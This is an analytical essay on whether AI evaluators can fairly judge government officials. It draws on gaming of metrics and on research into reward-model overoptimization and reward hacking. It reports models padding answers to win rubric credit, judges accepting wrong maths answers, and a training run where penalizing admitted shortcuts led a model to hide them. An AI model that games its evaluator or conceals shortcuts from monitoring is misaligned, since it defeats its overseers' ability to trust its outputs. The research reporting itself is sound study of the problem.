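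Judging officials on more criteria can also backfire. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan paper, cites research on welfare programs run by corruptible staff, where adding more indicators of poverty to the eligibility rules can send more benefits to the wrong people because it becomes harder to verify who qualifies. An AI evaluator would ease this problem if it could check the extra criteria against other records. But a criterion like "shows concern for the elderly" might only give officials something else to write about.

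### When officials supply the evidence

Medicare Advantage shows what can happen when the people who gain from a detailed record also supply it. The US government pays private insurers in the program more for sicker patients and relies on diagnoses the insurers report. According to *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026), insurers respond by reporting more diagnoses, or more severe ones, a practice called upcoding. The paper cites a projection that upcoding would cost the government an extra $40 billion in 2025, with no clear benefit to patients. Insurers also pay contractors to search patients' charts for more diagnoses to report.

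Insurers can upcode even when the government looks at many diagnoses instead of a single number, because they can add to much of a patient's file themselves. Officials rarely have an insurer's budget, but they may have many staff who write reports. Some have already gamed a formula with many inputs. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of Colombia, where the government let local officials see the rule that decided who qualified for a social program. The manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

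Collusion makes faking even easier. In Baotou, one company forged several documents that should have been checks on each other. Colleagues often have reason to cooperate, since a whole office may share the credit for a good result. Rivals for promotion have more reason to expose a fraud, but competition among Chinese city leaders seems to have led them to match each other's exaggerations.

### Keeping things off the record

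Omission may be the easiest way to game a broad evaluator. An official who makes a phone call instead of sending a message leaves no false document for the evaluator to detect. If officials did this routinely, the record would be least complete where the leadership most needed it.

Freedom of information laws offer some evidence on how common this is, because they let the public request records that officials once expected to stay private. *In Search of the Chill*, by Badgley, Dixon and Dozois, describes a study in which Canada's National Archives compared government records from before and after the country's 1983 access law. The archivists sampled records from seven areas of government and looked at their volume, their scope and how fully they documented events. Record-keeping had improved at the central agencies, although the archivists had expected to find that the law had done harm.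 A government task force, relying partly on the study, found no evidence that the law had affected how public servants created or managed records.

There was at least one exception. In May 1989 the Canadian Blood Committee, which handled blood supply policy, voted unanimously to destroy the recordings and transcripts of its executive meetings so that nobody could obtain them under the law.

British evidence shows a similar split between ordinary officials and people with more to hide. Worthy (2025) reports in *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20* that research in central and local government found no sign that officials were recording less. The officials thought they would get into more trouble for lacking a record than for having one. In earlier testimony published by openparliament.ca, Worthy mentioned a few local-government cases where people wrote down less, but called them isolated.

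The evidence on senior politicians is different. Worthy cites a Northern Ireland inquiry which found that people had deliberately kept no records of some meetings to frustrate freedom of information requests. During the Covid pandemic, the Welsh politician Vaughan Gething told colleagues that he was deleting a group's messages because a request could capture them.

These findings count against the idea that monitoring makes records less detailed everywhere, but they may understate how much people leave out. Archivists can't compare conversations that nobody wrote down, and the Canadian study covered only records judged worth preserving. Civil servants also run only a small risk that a stranger will ask for a particular email, whereas an AI evaluator might read every email and help decide their careers. Under those conditions, they would probably keep more out of writing.

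However, a leadership can punish officials for leaving things out of the record. The British officials kept good records partly because they expected trouble if they didn't. An AI evaluator could similarly count missing minutes or an unexplained decision against an official. That would make omission riskier, though officials might respond by writing minutes that contain little information.

### Measuring the cost of faking in Kenya

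If leaders knew how hard each kind of evidence is to fake, they could design their evaluator to account for it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested this idea in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Participants installed an app, modeled on those lenders use to judge creditworthiness, that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use.

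In some weeks the app paid people a flat amount whatever they did, so the researchers could see their normal behavior. In other weeks it paid them to change one behavior at a randomly chosen rate, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers used these responses to estimate how hard each behavior was to change.

The estimates partly support the case for broad evaluation. The cost parameter, which corresponds to k in the model above, was 0.48 for calls people made and 1.11 for calls they received. Complex patterns, such as how much the length of a person's calls varied, were harder to change than simple averages. But people at the 90th percentile of ability to manipulate the app found it twice as easy as those at the 10th.

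In the final stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted from their phone use that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two scoring rules. One was a standard machine-learning rule, designed as if people would go on behaving normally. The other was a "strategy-robust" rule, which allowed for how much people would probably change each behavior once it affected their pay. The researchers also randomized whether people saw the formula or only the characteristic that earned the payment.

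The standard rule's typical error was $3.78 when its formula was hidden and $4.64 when people could see it, an increase of 23%. The robust rule's typical error was $4.13 when people could see its formula, 11% less than the standard rule's. Disclosing the formula and switching to the robust rule at the same time therefore raised the error by only 9.3%. These figures average over all the characteristics. For income alone, the difference between the two rules was small enough to be due to chance.

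The adjustments for income were modest. The standard rule rewarded making calls and receiving texts, and penalized sending texts. The robust rule kept most of the reward for calls, which were fairly hard to fake, and dropped received texts. It cut the penalty for sending texts by almost three-quarters and added a penalty for evening texts, which were somewhat harder to manipulate.

The researchers also simulated the common alternative of refitting a standard rule whenever people's behavior changes, under conditions chosen to make manipulation very damaging. The standard rule's squared error was 0.25 on honest behavior and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Refitting never converged and swung between bad rules. The robust rule's error was higher on honest behavior, at 7.27, but only 6.86 after people responded.

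The experiment is encouraging, but it was much simpler than judging officials. Each rule used at most three behaviors, the rewards were a few dollars a week, and phone use predicted income only weakly to begin with. Calling more people also doesn't make anyone richer, so the experiment couldn't test whether a rule encourages real improvement.

A leadership would also lack the data that made the robust rule possible. The researchers knew people's incomes from a survey and had seen how they behaved without incentives. Officials may have been gaming their records for years, and nobody has a survey of their true quality. The online appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) adapts the method to cases where people are already manipulating a rule, but the rule must still vary at random. A province could try this by rewarding different things in different counties, but officials might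 well object to having their promotions depend on an experiment.

Guessing the costs would be easier than measuring them, but less reliable. The researchers asked 171 people, including PhDs in related fields and staff of the center that ran the experiment, to predict how people would respond to the incentives. The costs implied by their predictions correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. Leaders who trusted their instincts about what officials can fake would probably make many mistakes.

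### Giving manipulable evidence less weight

If all officials faked equally well, faking would raise every score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. When their ability to fake differs, as it did in Kenya, a high score could reflect either good work or skilled faking.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show why a decision-maker in this position should deliberately give the data less weight than it seems to deserve. In their model, each person has a natural level η, which the decision-maker wants to know, and a gaming ability γ. The decision-maker sees only x:

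x = η + m·β·γ

Here m is how easy the data is to manipulate, and β is its weight in the decision. People manipulate the data more when it has more weight, so x reveals less about η.

In Frankel and Kartik's worked example, η and γ vary equally and independently and m is 1. If the decision-maker also corrects for the average amount of manipulation, the average squared error is:

error = (1 − β)² + β⁴

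The first term is the error from underweighting real differences between people, and the second is the error from rewarding gaming. Taking the data at face value (β = 1) gives an error of 1, no better than ignoring the data (β = 0). A decision-maker who kept refitting the rule to people's latest behavior would settle at a weight of about 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The best weight is about 0.59, with an error of 0.29.

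The best weight, 0.59, is hard to stick to. At that weight people manipulate less and the data becomes more reliable, so a fresh analysis would give a higher weight, about 0.74. If the decision-maker switches to it, the manipulation returns. Leaders who can rewrite their own rules at any time may find it especially hard to keep from raising the weight.

Frankel and Kartik assume that people respond to the rule only by gaming it. Many officials would also work harder, and a leadership that reduced the weight of the whole score would lose some of that effort. In the model of effort and faking, halving the reward for a high score halves both, so the share of the score that comes from faking doesn't change. A leadership would do better to reduce only the weight of the evidence that is easiest to fake.

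Kaur and colleagues find that excluding data only because people can manipulate it is generally a mistake. They recommend dropping it when something harder to manipulate can take its place. If it is informative and the remaining evidence is about as easy to manipulate, it may be worth keeping. This is a reason not to discard officials' own reports entirely. An AI evaluator could probably ignore a county head's account of a land dispute if it had statements from both families, but the county head's report may be the only evidence of why the county chose one policy over another.

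The US agency that runs Medicare also limits what insurers can gain by exaggerating. It now gives uncomplicated diabetes and diabetes with complications the same weight in its payment formula, so an insurer earns nothing extra by reporting complications. An appraisal could similarly give equal credit for "completed" and "completed with distinction" if officials choose the wording themselves.

All these methods require a formula with adjustable weights. A leadership could apply the methods to a rubric, but a language model that gives one overall score has no such weights. The leadership could tell the model to rely less on officials' own reports, but would have to test whether the instruction changed the verdicts by the right amount.

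## What happens when a learned evaluator becomes the target

Companies that train language models have much the same problem as leaders who oversee thousands of officials. They want good answers but can't read them all, so they use a second AI system to score them. Researchers can repeat this kind of training under controlled conditions and check the results with a better judge, which nobody can do with a provincial government. Their experiments probably give the most precise evidence on what happens to true quality under strong pressure to score well with a learned evaluator.

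This second system, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people would prefer from their choices between pairs of answers. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores more highly. The answers' true quality usually improves at first, but it may later stall or fall while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization.

Researchers can't detect overoptimization from the proxy score alone. They also need a reference judge, a stronger evaluator (or a panel of them) that isn't used in training. They use its scores as a substitute for true quality, although it makes mistakes too.

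### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a reward model's score diverges from the score of the judge it was trained to imitate. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the reference judge. They had it label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels. Then they optimized language models against the smaller reward models and tracked both scores.

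They optimized for the reward model's score in two ways. Best-of-n selection generates n answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning updates the language model over many rounds so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

To measure the pressure, they used the KL divergence, which describes how far a model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. For each answer the optimized model gives, divide its new probability by its old one and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. If every answer had become 100 times as likely as before, it would be ln 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n selection it depends only on the number of drafts:

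KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and found that the gain in true quality, R, followed a different curve for each method:

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how much quality improves at first, and β describes how quickly the improvement runs out. Both depend on the reward model. With best-of-n selection, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The table shows this for two evaluators with invented coefficients. Both have α = 1, but β is 0.2 for the better evaluator and 0.4 for the worse one.

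| Drafts (n) | d | Quality gain, β = 0.2 | Quality gain, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

Quality peaks near 1,400 drafts with the better evaluator and then declines slowly. With the worse one, it peaks near 12 drafts, and the whole gain is gone by 1,400. The proxy score would be higher at 1,400 drafts than at 12 in both cases, so someone who saw only that score couldn't tell which evaluator they had.

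The turning point in reinforcement learning is even more sensitive to the evaluator. It occurs where ln d = α/β − 1, so with the same invented coefficients, halving β from 0.4 to 0.2 would move it from a d of about 4.5 to about 55. This doesn't mean that reinforcement learning is safer, because its coefficients have to be fitted separately and Gao and colleagues found that it needed a larger KL divergence than best-of-n selection to produce either the gains or the damage.

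The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula seems to apply more widely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model.

Promoting whichever of 100 county heads has the highest proxy score resembles best-of-n selection, which picks the highest-scoring of 100 drafts. It applies optimization pressure even if none of the county heads tries to game the score. In the table, quality is still rising at 100 drafts with the better evaluator but has already fallen by more than a quarter from its peak with the worse one. The comparison is loose, because the drafts in the experiment all came from one model, while county heads differ in many ways.

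### Why quality turns down

Part of the gap between the scores is luck. If a score is true quality plus random error, the top-scoring draft is likely to be one of the luckiest. When the errors are independent of quality and both follow a bell curve, the expected result is:

gain in quality = gain in score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality and error vary equally, a draft that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better on average. But this kind of error can't make quality fall as scores rise, because drafts with higher scores are still better on average.

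Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from pushing answers outside the range of examples the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in those examples, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. An AI evaluator of officials could go wrong in the same way. Suppose only careful county heads used to keep detailed minutes. An evaluator trained on files from that time would treat detailed minutes as a sign of care, even after every county head had started keeping them.

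Evaluators also lose information when they reduce a record to a score. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that a valid proof and a fabricated argument might receive the same score. Optimization then favors whichever is easier to produce, much as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem.

The formulas leave out deliberate manipulation. Gao and colleagues believed that their models were too weak to manipulate the evaluator on purpose, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. Officials can, so the shape of the curve is a better guide to their behavior than any specific number of drafts calculated from it.

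### How much a better-informed evaluator helps

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training comparisons also improved the results. A leadership might hope to solve the problem by collecting more expert verdicts on past files. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much that would help. They proved that in a simplified model, the largest possible gain in quality grows roughly as:

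√(the smaller of ln M and K)

If an evaluator learned from M comparisons, optimizing answers against it stops improving them once the optimization pressure K, measured as KL divergence, exceeds about ln M. Beyond that point, the evaluator has too little information to distinguish the best answers from those that merely look best.

If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested this range, using a 70-billion-parameter reference judge and picking the best of up to 8,192 answers to each question. In their main test, the formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak quality and a plain logarithm for 99.0%. The data barely distinguish between the two, but both imply that extra comparisons bring quickly diminishing returns.

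This may be too pessimistic about an AI evaluator of officials. The proof assumes that the evaluator's only information about quality comes from the comparisons, but a large language model already has a good deal of information about land disputes and forged invoices before it is given any verdicts. A leadership with few reliable verdicts should probably still make less depend on the score. Frankel and Kartik's model of manipulable data led to similar advice for a different reason.

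### Training against a rubric

Most proposals for judging officials use a general language model that follows written criteria, not a reward model trained on comparisons. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judge at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions. An AI judge scored each answer against a rubric written for that question, and the score was the model's reward.

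For both medicine and science, the researchers ran the training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Their reference judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which applied the same rubrics but was not used in the training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both.

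At regular checkpoints, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the last checkpoint, and calculated how many of these credits were wrong:

wrong-credit rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all new credits)

With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the apparent progress was undeserved credit. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained against the weak judge in medicine, the rate climbed as it had for the smaller model.

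This did not show in the weak judge's scores. In medicine, the panel's score for the model rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end. Between steps 200 and 450, the model also lost a quarter of its improvement on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians. It still scored higher on both measures than before training, so overoptimization had undone only some of the progress.

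These results depend on the panel being right. Its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other. A credit counted as wrong only if all three members rejected it, so the true rates may be higher. The researchers could afford only one training run per setting, and another run might have given somewhat different figures.

They sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds of error, which would be easy to make when reading an official's file:

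- **Partial credit (36%).** The criterion asks for several things and the judge accepts some of them. A county head might get full marks for "consulted residents and changed the plan in response" after holding one meeting and changing nothing.
- **Filling in gaps (35%).** The judge credits something that the answer only implies. Minutes that record a dispute as settled might earn credit for hearing both sides.
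- **Loose matching (29%).** The judge accepts the right topic in place of the specific claim. A long passage on flood safety might count as evidence that someone inspected the dikes.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. All of these errors can occur without the writer stating anything false. Leaders who checked every sentence in the file might find them all true and still give undeserved credit.

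### What the rubric leaves out

A strong judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse work if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge against the same model before training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the earlier version on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them.

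On a seven-point scale, the trained model's scores rose from 4.56 to 5.63 for completeness but fell from 4.85 to 4.00 for factual correctness, from 5.71 to 2.80 for conciseness and from 4.91 to 3.89 overall. Its answers also became almost three times as long.

The researchers suspect the cause was what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact or a warning to see a doctor, and less than 9% to avoiding something, such as a false claim. Longer answers could meet more criteria but also contained more mistakes. This evidence is only correlational, but the pattern was weaker on HealthBench, where rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults and the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

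The comparison was somewhat biased against the trained model. When the panel judged without a rubric, it was told to rate conciseness and count false claims, so it looked for faults that the rubrics mostly ignored. Even so, the developers wanted overall quality, and the rubric score had stopped tracking it.

This also makes the tests of length bias less reassuring. Norman and colleagues found that recent AI judges had almost no preference for longer answers, but a judge without that bias could still reward length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion.

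Rubrics for officials would probably have the same imbalance. It is much easier to list what a good file should contain, such as minutes, consultations and reasons for decisions, than to list every way to run a county badly. Officials under such a rubric might produce complete files and govern worse. To watch for this, leaders could have a second evaluator judge some records as a whole, without the rubric, and look for cases where the two verdicts differ.

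### Accepting answers that aren't correct

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. Each problem has a known answer, so the true quality of a solution can be checked. The AI judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. An AI evaluator that reads only an official's own file would be in a similar position.

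Wang tested 12 pairings of model and judge. In every pairing where Wang recorded acceptance rates on new problems, the judge came to accept more of the model's answers. Accuracy did not improve by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, acceptance of the smaller model's answers rose from 57% to 91% while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. In the worst case, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge ended up accepting practically every answer when only 2% were correct.

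Most of the accepted mistakes were fluent solutions with an ordinary error. For example, the judge, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model, accepted a solution that correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Accuracy might have stayed flat because the models couldn't learn much from so little training. Wang tested this by rewarding them for correct answers instead. The larger model's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points, so the judge seems to have limited its improvement. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with the correct reward, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judge. The models exploited weaknesses that the judges had from the start. Wang notes that this isn't overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' sense, because quality didn't rise before it fell.

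Larger judges were harder to game within each model family. Wang measured how much a judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose, as a share of the largest possible rise. For the smaller model, this was 98% with Qwen's 1.5-billion-parameter judge, 82% with the 3-billion one and 37% with the 7-billion one. Size was a poor predictor across families, as the figure for judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters was 37% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo.

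All these judges were far smaller than today's leading models, and they answered yes or no without reasoning first. A current model would catch the faulty sum easily. It is harder to say whether it would catch a well-written but false account of a land settlement, because the text may contain nothing that can be checked the way a sum can.

### Choosing a judge by its accuracy

A leadership can pick the wrong evaluator if it tests candidates on old files with known outcomes and chooses the most accurate, as it naturally would. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found this problem with AI judges trained to say which of two short stories was better. Some judges reasoned before answering, and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories. The researchers then used each judge to train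 a story-writing model and had a larger reference judge rate the results. The judges that answered immediately produced the better writer in seven of eight matched settings.

Further training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful. One reasoning judge reached 79.2% accuracy partway through its training and 82.3% at the end, yet training with the earlier version produced a better writer.

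The reference judge in this study may have been biased. It belonged to the same model family as the others and also answered immediately, so it might have favored the same kinds of stories as the judges that came out ahead. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred those from the immediate-answer side 42 times, which is close to chance. In one setting, the reference judge rated the winning writer highly even though 94% of that writer's stories opened with the same line.

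Accuracy on fixed examples is still somewhat useful. In Wang's experiment, judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones generally held up better, though the link was loose, with a correlation of −0.69 between this ability and the rise in acceptance of wrong answers. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the judge that agreed with the panel more often also did much less damage. Most of these differences in accuracy were large. Raychev and colleagues' two versions differed by only 3 points, and a difference that small seems to be little help in predicting how a judge will perform once something is optimizing against it.

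Leaders who tested evaluators only on files from before the AI system arrived could therefore rule out the poor evaluators but might not find the best. They would learn more from files written by people trying to score well, if they could find out how good those people's conduct really was.

### Penalizing what a model admits

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model then wrote about shortcuts much less, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them more than tripled.

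An AI evaluator that marked officials down for what they admitted in messages might likewise teach them to stop admitting it.

### How officials differ from models in training

Officials get far fewer tries than the models in these experiments. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs each involved about a million scored answers (12,519 questions, 16 answers to each, five times over). An official appraised once a year gets perhaps 40 tries in a career. But gaming a weak evaluator may not take many tries. In Wang's experiment, the weakest judges were accepting many more wrong answers after fewer than 1,000 attempts, and in the invented example above, quality peaked at 12 drafts. Officials can also work out what an evaluator rewards by reading its criteria, without trial and error. If they can draft their reports with the same model that evaluates them, they could test hundreds of versions in private.

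Officials also get less feedback than a model does in training. Each of the model's answers receives its own score, which makes it fairly easy to tell which changes helped. An official who gets one grade for a year's work can't easily tell whether the new drainage project or the longer report improved the grade, although officials have other ways to find out.

The models in these experiments were trained almost entirely to raise a score, but many officials have a conscience, and a county head may refuse to lie even when lying would earn a higher score. This restraint should slow gaming, but promotions could weaken its effect over time. If scrupulous officials score a little lower, fewer of them will reach senior posts, even if no individual becomes less honest.

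An official caught forging documents may also lose their job or go to prison, while a model in training faces no penalty if researchers later discover that a high-scoring answer was wrong. Fear of exposure should deter forgery much more than it deters padding a report or meeting half of a criterion, which are hard to prove and usually break no rule. Officials who fear getting caught may therefore concentrate on exploiting the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

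Finally, much of an official's conduct is hard to change, which may slow gaming. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known weaknesses in an AI judge, such as a bonus for self-praise or for a rigid format, and trained a small model against it. The model exploited the weakness in six of eight settings. The rigid format spread through its answers more slowly than the other tricks, probably because it was harder to produce. When asked directly for the format, the model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The model also tended to discover a trick sooner if better answers were already more likely to contain it.

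An official can rewrite a report in an evening, or in minutes with an AI tool, but cleaning up a river may mean closing a factory that employs half a town. Overoptimization would therefore probably show up first in what officials write and only later, if at all, in the outcomes that sensors and inspectors record. The difficulty of making real changes also discourages honest improvement. Early training can improve a model's answers, as Gao and colleagues found when they measured an initial rise in true quality, but officials have to do more work to improve. The rise could therefore be smaller among officials, or missing altogether if better writing is enough to raise the score.

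## How people learn and respond to what a machine judge rewards

Officials may get only one grade a year, but they talk to each other, read the rules and have their own AI tools. To learn what scores well, they can study published ratings, copy colleagues who won promotion, or try out drafts on a similar model. Officials who let an AI assistant write the record may not need to learn what scores well.

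### Ways to find out what scores well

When a leadership publishes its ratings and explains them, officials with low grades can improve or appeal. But other officials also learn from the explanations what to write. Suppose a county head publicly loses marks because the minutes left out residents' objections. Within a month, every county in the province could have objections in its minutes, whether or not any resident had raised them. Publishing ratings without reasons would reveal less, but officials could still collect a few hundred files and look for what the high scorers had in common, and an AI tool could do most of that work.

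Officials can copy promoted colleagues without any explanation from the leadership. They know who got promoted and can often get that person's reports. They can't tell which parts helped, so they will probably copy good habits, such as visiting people who complain, along with irrelevant ones, such as a favorite slogan. There seems to be no research on this kind of copying under an AI evaluator. Learning this way would probably be slow, because promotions are rare and depend on more than the score.

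Officials can learn much faster by testing drafts, asking a chatbot to grade a report against the appraisal criteria, revising it and asking again. Companies may already do something similar. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) mentions anecdotal evidence that investor relations departments test draft reports on algorithms before publishing them. The method works only if the chatbot scores reports much as the evaluator does, as it would if a county drafted its reports with the provincial model that judged them. An official who tested enough drafts could reach the point of overoptimization.

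An official who leaves the writing to an AI assistant might get a higher score without changing their conduct or intending to cheat. If developers trained the assistant and the evaluator on similar text, the evaluator may score the assistant's ordinary style highly.

People can also plant text in a document to sway an AI reader, which is closer to tampering than to learning its taste.

### Whether AI evaluators favor AI-written text

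In many tests, AI judges prefer text written by AI. Laurito and colleagues had five language models choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. Żatuchin (2026) reanalyzed the results in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. Each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose GPT-4's 36% of the time.

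Żatuchin tested whether each model favored its own writing. If so, officials would need to practice on the exact model that the leadership used. On average, a model chose its own text only about 2 percentage points more often than expected from how often it chose AI text in general and how often that text was chosen overall. That difference could easily be chance, and the experiment was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected a difference of 5 points. Practice on one model would therefore probably carry over to another.

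This conclusion is based on five models, all from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company with a commercial interest in the answer. Other research he cites is mixed. When 20 AI judges compared their own answers with another model's answers of equal quality, eight favored their own and nine favored the other model's. Some studies also found that judges favored models from their own family by 3 to 12 points.

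The preference for AI text can be strong in hiring. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people wrote before AI writing tools became common and had language models rewrite the opening summary. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. They measured bias as the share of choices that went to the model's version minus the share that went to the person's. After adjusting for features of the writing such as length and tone, they found a bias of 67 to 82 points for the five large models. A bias of 82 points means the model chose its own version 91% of the time.

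Better writing doesn't fully explain this preference, because the models that Xu and colleagues checked against human readers also chose their own summaries when the readers preferred the person's. The researchers then simulated five human-written and five AI-written summaries competing for four interviews. Candidates who used the same model as the evaluator were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation.

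Telling the evaluator to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced GPT-4o's bias from 82 points to 61, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3's from 72 to 60. Letting two very small models vote alongside the main evaluator reduced both models' bias to about 30 points. But leaders might not want small models on the panel, since small judges were easy to fool in Wang's experiment with mathematics problems.

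As more candidates use AI, which tool they choose may matter more than whether they use one. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10, and they broadly agreed on which models wrote the best letters. When they saw only the letter, the same candidate scored about a point higher on average with a letter from the highest-rated model than with one from the lowest-rated.

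Similarity in meaning to the job advertisement raised the evaluators' scores the most, with nearly three times the influence of readability, the next most important feature. An official's equivalent would be a report that closely echoes the appraisal criteria. Officials could write such a report themselves, but an AI assistant with the criteria in its prompt would probably echo them without being asked.

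When the evaluators also saw the candidate's CV, the letter mattered much less. The top writer's advantage over the average fell from 0.45 points to 0.12. This supports the hopeful view of AI judgment, because an official's prose should likewise matter less to an evaluator that also sees audits and complaints. But DeepSeek V3.2's rankings of the writers became more biased once it had the CV.

Small differences in score can still change who gets chosen. In the worst case Pagan and colleagues found, 25 strong candidates used an unpopular writer and 25 weaker ones used a popular writer. About two strong candidates lost their places as a result, besides about two who would have lost them anyway because the scores were noisy.

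If every official used the same assistant, none would gain an advantage, but a judge might learn less about them from their reports. Pagan and colleagues cite Galdin and Silbert, who found that AI had made written applications on the job site Freelancer.com so uninformative that employers hired high-ability workers 19% less often.

AI evaluators also seem to favor predictable text. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a study of feedback on students' work, suggests this may be why AI graders rated their own feedback higher, and teaching assistants' feedback lower, than human experts did. An AI judge might underrate an honest but unusual account of a land dispute for the same reason.

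AI judges can have preferences about content as well as style. In tests described in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), most AI résumé screeners marked down candidates whose résumés expressed caution about AI, even though the caution was professionally worded and stressed verification and accountability. An evaluator with this bias might penalize a county head for reporting that an AI tool had made mistakes. Other officials would then have a reason not to report such mistakes.

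### Companies that write for algorithms

For more than two decades, investors have used software to download and analyze the financial reports of public companies in the United States. Cao and colleagues studied 324,607 annual and quarterly reports from 2004 to 2016. They generally attributed a download to a machine if the same internet address had requested reports from more than 50 companies that day. By this measure, machines' share of downloads rose from 39% in 2003 to 78% in 2016.

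Many of these programs judged a report's tone by counting its negative words. An older, general-purpose word list from Harvard counted words like "liability" as negative, though they are routine in accounts. In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list designed for financial reports, which became a standard tool for algorithms. If companies were writing for machines, those with the most machine readers should have begun avoiding the words on the new list after 2011, but not the words on the Harvard list.

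Cao and colleagues found roughly that. Companies with many machine readers and companies with few followed similar trends in their use of the new list's words relative to the Harvard list's until 2011, then diverged. An increase of one standard deviation in machine downloads was associated with an extra fall of 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points in the share of words that the new list counted as negative, or about 5% of the average share. Across all companies, words such as "restatement", "misstatement" and "declined" became 10% to 35% rarer.

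Use of the Harvard list's negative words didn't fall, and in one analysis it rose. Some companies may therefore have replaced words on the new list with synonyms. Such a change in wording wouldn't fix an underlying problem, such as accounts that need correcting.

In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that takes account of how the words in a sentence relate to each other, so swapping a single word should be less effective against it. In a later draft, Cao and colleagues compared companies before and after BERT's release. Companies whose investors had more AI expertise reduced their share of sentences that BERT classed as negative, relative to other companies. The data ended in 2019, so these companies seem to have adapted to BERT within about a year.

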